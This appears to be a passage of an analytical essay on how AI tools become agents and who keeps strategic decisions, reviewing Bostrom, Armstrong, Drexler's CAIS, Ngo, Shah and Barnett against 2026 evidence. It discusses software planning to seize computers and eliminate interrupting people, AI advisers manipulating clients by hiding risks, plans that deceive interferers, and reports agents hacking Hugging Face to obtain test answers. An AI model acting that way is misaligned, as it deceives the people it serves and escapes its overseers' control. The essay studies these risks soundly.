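The models also had a clear score to optimize. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which is even harder to score. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers agree with its verdicts 77% of the time. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, a reward for good choices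 is hard to define, and reinforcement learning will probably be slower to improve how models choose problems.

### Agency that nobody asked for

Bostrom argues that software can begin to behave like an agent while searching for an answer, and his argument does not require agents to learn better than tools. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern's essay quotes, a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a solution. Sophisticated software will also plan the search, deciding which possibilities to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. In doing so it may come across an "unorthodox idea", such as acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who might interrupt it. If it carries out that plan, it has begun to behave like an agent even though the programmer only wanted an answer.

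Bostrom expected such plans to appear when the software's abilities "reach a sufficiently high level". This implies little change before some threshold and a very short conversion lag after it, since no customer or manager has to decide anything. Bostrom did not say where the threshold was. The argument also requires the search to have some means of affecting the world, because a program that can only rearrange its own calculations can't carry out a plan to buy a computer. An execution loop with internet access provides that means, but whoever adds one has already built an agent.

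In Armstrong's version, *Tools want to become agents*, a person makes the tool an agent by carrying out its plan. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, which include the AI itself. Good plans use resources efficiently, so Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better the smarter the AI is. The plan needn't be explicit about this. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

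A reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. That seems right, but the danger then depends on whether somebody follows the plan. Armstrong also said that the argument certainly held in a toy example, and that the real question was how well the example generalized.

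Another reader suggested that the crucial ability was thinking about self-modification, since a tool can't recommend changing itself if it has no model of itself. Armstrong's own premises also imply that turning the tool into an agent is the best plan only if the agent would do the work better than the people and software already available. In March 2023, GPT-4 as an agent could reliably manage only very short tasks, so an accurate planner would have advised most users against turning it into one. By late 2026 the same advice would be bad for many coding tasks. Armstrong's threshold is therefore reached at different times for different kinds of work, at about the point where agents become worth using anyway.

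The record from 2022 to 2026 doesn't appear to show a sudden threshold of either kind. Agents improved fairly steadily, and people built them on purpose, starting when they barely worked, without needing a tool to recommend the idea. Both arguments were about far more capable planners, so a threshold could still lie ahead.

Some AI systems have shown behavior of the sort Bostrom described. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found an unorthodox way to get the answers to a test. Their behavior supports Bostrom's claim about where a powerful search can lead. But they were already agents, with tools for acting on other computers, so their behavior provides little evidence about whether a system that only displays answers would start to act.

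More capable models don't always find more of these plans, either. Jaffe and Sherburn checked their runs for forbidden shortcuts, the most common of which was training on data reserved for checking the results. They found none in the final submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or two other leading models. This is partly because they had written the instructions and designed the problems to discourage cheating, but it is still some evidence against the idea that such plans simply come with greater ability.

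Armstrong's less dramatic possibility, that people might end up always following a tool's advice, is harder to rule out. People would still formally give their approval, so a count of systems that act without approval would not include such cases.

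## Task-by-task AI services and who keeps the strategic decisions

Bostrom and Armstrong both pictured a single very capable system that might turn into an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that anyone would need such a system. In his model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence belongs to a large collection of systems rather than to any one of them. Each system, or "service", does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of the tasks is building new services, so the collection can eventually cover any kind of work. Drexler defines "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean the same as "general" in AGI.

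### Agents with bounded jobs

Drexler predicted a great many agents, if an agent is anything that carries out its own choices. He included "stable, task-focused agents" among the services, and one of his main examples is the self-driving car, which acts without approval. People often misread his report as a forecast that agents would lose out to tools.

He even gave a reason why such agents should spread quickly. A self-driving car's manufacturer can pool the experience of the whole fleet and send every car the improved software, so N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. Pooling also reduces the time each owner spends supervising. Suppose driving involves 10,000 unusual situations, and each requires ten minutes of human advice the first time it occurs. The owner of a single car would spend almost 1,700 hours giving advice, but with 100,000 cars the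 average would be one minute per car.

Drexler argued that AI could improve through many separate research tools, with no system rewriting itself, and that a full set of services could do whatever a single, self-modifying agent with open-ended goals could do. He was responding to the view that such an agent was almost unavoidable, either because self-improving AI would turn into one or because one would be too valuable to resist building. In engineering, for example, one service would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into specifications, and others would generate and test designs. People would then choose among the results. None of these services would have the job of improving itself or changing the world in general.

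Drexler saw little practical value in a general agent, but he thought the dream of AGI was so widespread that it would probably be "realized unless actively prevented". He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

This argument implies only an order of events. Drexler wrote that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. A system able to improve itself into a superintelligence must first be good at AI development, and its developers could use that ability to build services instead. He did not estimate how much earlier services would arrive. The words in brackets make the claim hard to test, since a general agent that arrived first would refute "will" but not "readily could".

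### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler's clearest statement about handing over control distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions are fast and narrow, like steering a missile or placing a trade. He expected competition to push people to hand these decisions to AI once its combination of speed and quality beat theirs.

This trigger can come before AI has better judgment than people. If a trading opportunity lasts a tenth of a second, a program that is right 55% of the time will beat a person who is right 60% of the time but needs two seconds to decide. After the trigger, the lag should be short wherever slower rivals lose. In share trading, however, it was about nine years because exchanges had to be rebuilt around computers.

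Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious criteria. Drexler argued that people could benefit from AI here without giving up control: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." A leader in a hurry could look over a short list of good plans and pick one by instinct. Slow deliberation also wouldn't rule out a fast response. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike.

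He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone "forcibly dislodged" them, perhaps because more powerful people had stopped trusting them. He set no date for this, and under his argument it might never happen.

In the nuclear example, a leader who approves a plan for automatic responses formally keeps the strategic decision but hands over every later decision the plan covers. A broader plan therefore leaves the leader less to decide. Drexler suggested that approved strategies could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances", but those are the circumstances in which people would most want a say.

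Choosing among options is also of little use if the adviser can manipulate the choice, as Armstrong had warned in 2012. Drexler proposed to address this by changing what developers reward. Suppose a plan would earn a client $10 million if adopted. If the adviser is rewarded for what the client actually earns, it benefits from raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 90%, perhaps by hiding the plan's risks, because expected earnings rise from $5 million to $9 million. If it is instead rewarded for what the plan would earn *if adopted*, it scores $10 million in both cases, so it gains nothing by pushing the client to adopt the plan.

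This solves one problem neatly, but as Drexler recognized, it doesn't help if the plan has terrible side effects that the adviser's forecast leaves out. He also thought developers competing for users might still build systems that give appealing rather than good advice.

### Fast research with people outside the loop

Competition seems likely to force people out of AI research, because a developer who waits for human approval falls behind. Drexler thought developers could avoid this outcome by separating three kinds of human involvement. A person who *participates* performs a step in the research, and the rest of the process may have to wait for it. Someone who *guides* the research sets its objectives and assesses the results, while someone who *monitors* it watches for danger and can intervene.

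If a system runs one-hour experiments and a person takes an hour on average to approve each new one, approval halves the pace. If the person instead sets a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday, while a colleague watches the experiments as they run, the system never has to wait for approval. Drexler concluded that developers could gain speed by removing human participation while keeping human guidance and monitoring.

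He limited this argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, whose results need not directly affect the outside world. Products that do affect it would often need a lot of human involvement during development. This implies a very fast pace for basic research, once AI can do the steps, and a slower pace for applications.

But monitoring becomes harder as the research speeds up. A person who can read ten experiment logs a day can read all of them when there are ten experiments a day, but only 1% when there are a thousand. Drexler expected other AI systems to help with the reading. The separation between research and the world is also weaker than he assumed. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had started in a test environment, and nobody had deployed them as a product.

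### Ngo and Shah on whether services would last

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified agent. His first example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to a separate essay-writing service.

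Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have parts. He objected to requiring that people specify or even understand what each part does, because a system that learns its own internal structure usually performs better. He pointed out that without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and we would learn nothing about safety from the label.

He also argued that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, combining them in one system is more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Even if the services stayed separate, something would have to coordinate them. A coordinator that managed long and complicated projects would need broad knowledge of the world, and its own goals might be hard to keep bounded.

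In Ngo's best-known example, a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once the chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. Narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

But Ngo was "broadly sympathetic" to the idea that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as people do. His argument implies a substantial period of services followed by a shift to unified agents. Strategic control would pass to AI soon after human leaders stopped contributing anything, but he did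 not say when that would be.

Shah, who published a summary of Drexler's report the same month, gave a reason to expect services first. The methods of the time all produced systems that optimized over a limited period, such as one game. Nobody knew how to train a system to plan over years, but connecting several bounded systems looked easier. One service could spend an hour writing a plan, and another could read it and carry out the next step. Together they could complete a long project, although neither had been trained to pursue a long-term goal. An execution loop that writes a to-do list and works through it has much the same structure.

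A critic asked Shah why the bounds would make this arrangement safe, since a service given only an hour to plan a cure for cancer could still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah admitted that he had put the point badly. The dangerous goal would be in the plan rather than in the planner. That helps only if someone inspects the plan before the other service carries it out. The critic also suspected that people would connect such services almost as soon as they had them, in which case Drexler's interval between services and general agents might be too short to matter.

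Shah expected a system trained as a whole to overtake a collection of separate services at any given task once developers had enough data, computing power and model capacity. Two years later he described a moving frontier. Combinations of services would do the hardest tasks of the day, and integrated systems would gradually take over those tasks while people found harder work for new combinations.

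For each task, the delay depends on how fast those resources grow. If the integrated system needed 100 times as much training computation as the services, and developers increased their computation fivefold every year, it would replace the services in just under three years. These numbers are invented. The example describes a change in how developers build AI, and the integrated system could still be a tool.

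### One general model in many roles

Language models largely vindicated Ngo's point about shared abilities, since developers found that training one model on many kinds of tasks at once worked well. In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that packing many abilities into a single agent would only hide the complexity of building them.

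Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) discussed the consequences for pace. Barnett had understood CAIS as a world in which companies train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks to automate. Automation would then spread slowly across the economy. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this, and some readers told him Drexler hadn't.

Barnett's alternative was the foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to a particular task at little extra cost. He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Training a separate system costs $1 trillion per task. A foundation model costs $999 billion, and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. Extending his example to more tasks gives:

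| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One foundation model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | about $2 trillion |

If each task needs a separate system, automating the thousandth costs as much as automating the first, whereas with a foundation model the first task costs $1 trillion and each later one costs $1 billion. Barnett therefore expected automation to arrive in "one big innovation 'lump'" instead of over decades.

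The lump may still take years to arrive, because models become general by degrees. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that increase would take 7 to 14 years, though better training methods would shorten it. His argument concerns the cost of creating the ability. A hospital would still have to connect the adapted model to its records and decide what the model may do, so most of the conversion lag could remain.

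Barnett defended other parts of CAIS. He expected specialized versions of models to survive because smaller models are cheaper to run, and a translator doesn't need the general knowledge of a chief executive. He also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge, unified system. A commenter objected that GPT-4's many copies had the same training and much the same values. Barnett replied that the copies did not pursue common plans, and that GPT-4 was just the sort of bounded service Drexler had described.

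Systems in 2026 fit parts of both descriptions, because developers often assign copies of one general model to different roles. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well with and without a separate model to run its experiments. This is mild evidence both against Ngo's claim that such tasks are hard to divide and against any large advantage from dividing them.

The same commenter wrote that Drexler had predicted for many years that a "singularity", meaning runaway technological change, would happen in 2026. If so, he was unusually specific about when powerful AI would arrive. But the remark is a second-hand account from 2023, and it doesn't include an estimate of the lag between AI becoming able to do a job and being used as an agent.

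### Drexler's defense

Drexler still argues that specialization will win. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he admitted that in 2019 he had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become. He now gives the general model the role of understanding requests and coordinating specialists.

Part of his case is about cost. Training a model takes computation roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of training data, and larger models need proportionally more data, so the cost rises with the square of the size. For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion.

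Developers have still mostly preferred large models to specialized ones. Drexler thinks this is because specialized models need experts to choose the data and check the results, and someone to coordinate the models, so it has been easier to spend money on computation. He expects AI to take over much of that work. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

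Drexler's evidence that the wider industry was moving the same way is much weaker. It came largely from Claude's summary of a report by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. He disclosed this, said he had not verified it, and warned readers not to cite the details as facts. Biomni is better evidence that such systems work, but most of its components are ordinary software and databases rather than the specialized AI models his cost argument is about.

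In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the start of 2026, Drexler argued that AI had continued to develop along the lines he expected. He interpreted "agentic" products as ways of organizing bounded tasks, without systems pursuing goals autonomously. This reasonably describes a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops. But such an agent may still change fifty files without anyone approving any of the edits, so his defense of CAIS is compatible with rapid agentization.

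The essay also keeps Drexler's earlier division of labor. Competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialized systems carry out the parts of the chosen plan. Drexler presents this as something people could choose to build and says he is not making a prediction. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, one question he leaves mostly unanswered is what happens in situations where people would want agents.

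### AI research as a test

Drexler's 2019 report is most specific about AI research, where change has been quick. According to company figures in *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, Claude wrote a "low single-digit" percentage of Anthropic's code before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of its September code contributions at over 90%.

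If the launch of Claude Code is the capability date, the lag before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code was under 15 months, because the share must have passed half before it reached four-fifths. The figures don't show how much of the code an agent wrote without approval, since engineers still direct and review the work. Anthropic is also a poor guide to other companies, because it makes the product and knows it better than they do.

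Claude took on writing code, which is execution, sooner than deciding what to investigate, as Drexler's division would suggest. It was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. Anthropic estimates that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, while people led the rest. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

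In Drexler's terms, people who lead projects are still participating, and probably still slowing the work down, while people who supervise research led by Claude have moved towards guidance and monitoring. The six-month rise suggests that people can make this change quickly once they consider the model good enough, but Anthropic also released better models during those months, so the two effects are hard to separate.

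Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems but was "not there yet" on an AI that could design and develop its own successor unaided. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described OpenAI's announced plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. That plan leaves almost no room for a conversion lag, since OpenAI evidently intends to use these systems as soon as they work.

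Drexler expects improvements to accumulate gradually. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he compares current tools with the software that freed researchers from deriving each neural network's training formulas by hand. He calls the full automation of research tasks a question of "timelines, not outcomes", but offers no timeline. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause a sudden acceleration. CSET also noted that some observers saw AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software.

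### Who decides what to pursue

Most of this evidence concerns the wide range of decisions between firing at a missile and choosing a national strategy. In Claude Code sessions, people still made most of the planning decisions, such as what to build. Leading a research project involves bigger choices than that, but much smaller ones than deciding whether a company should enter a new market. AI has begun to take over some decisions that Drexler's two categories don't clearly cover.

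Decisions about releasing powerful models are closer to what he meant by strategy. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview both had high stakes, allowed time for deliberation and required weighing safety against revenue. The companies say people made both decisions, informed by test results. The Navy's Phalanx gun involves a similar division between the crew and the machine.

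These examples concern formal authority, which may be the last thing to change. A chief executive who approves every plan an AI proposes has kept control in Drexler's sense but is redundant in Ngo's. Data on how often leaders reject or alter AI advice, and whether the results are better when they do, would be more informative.

Ngo's condition for replacing a chief executive is also harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a decision puts $1 billion at risk and the executive's time costs $10,000. By the break-even rule, the executive's review is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of losing the money by more than 1 in 100,000. An executive whose judgment is much worse than the AI's could still lower it that much by occasionally noticing something the AI missed, as long as they don't also overrule the AI when it is right.

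Finding out whether they do could take a long time. Even chess players needed about a decade to settle the same question. Suppose an executive who overrules the AI is right 60% of the time. A company would need about 150 such cases with clear outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this record from coin-flipping by the usual statistical standard. At ten cases a year, that would take 15 years, and by then both the executive and the AI would probably have been replaced.

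Investors who could compare many companies would learn faster. If 150 companies each recorded ten cases a year, investors would have enough evidence about executives in general within a couple of months of the outcomes becoming clear. Shareholders might then require executives to follow the AI's advice, or do without executives. Drexler's prediction allows for this, because shareholders are among the more powerful people who could withdraw their trust in executives.
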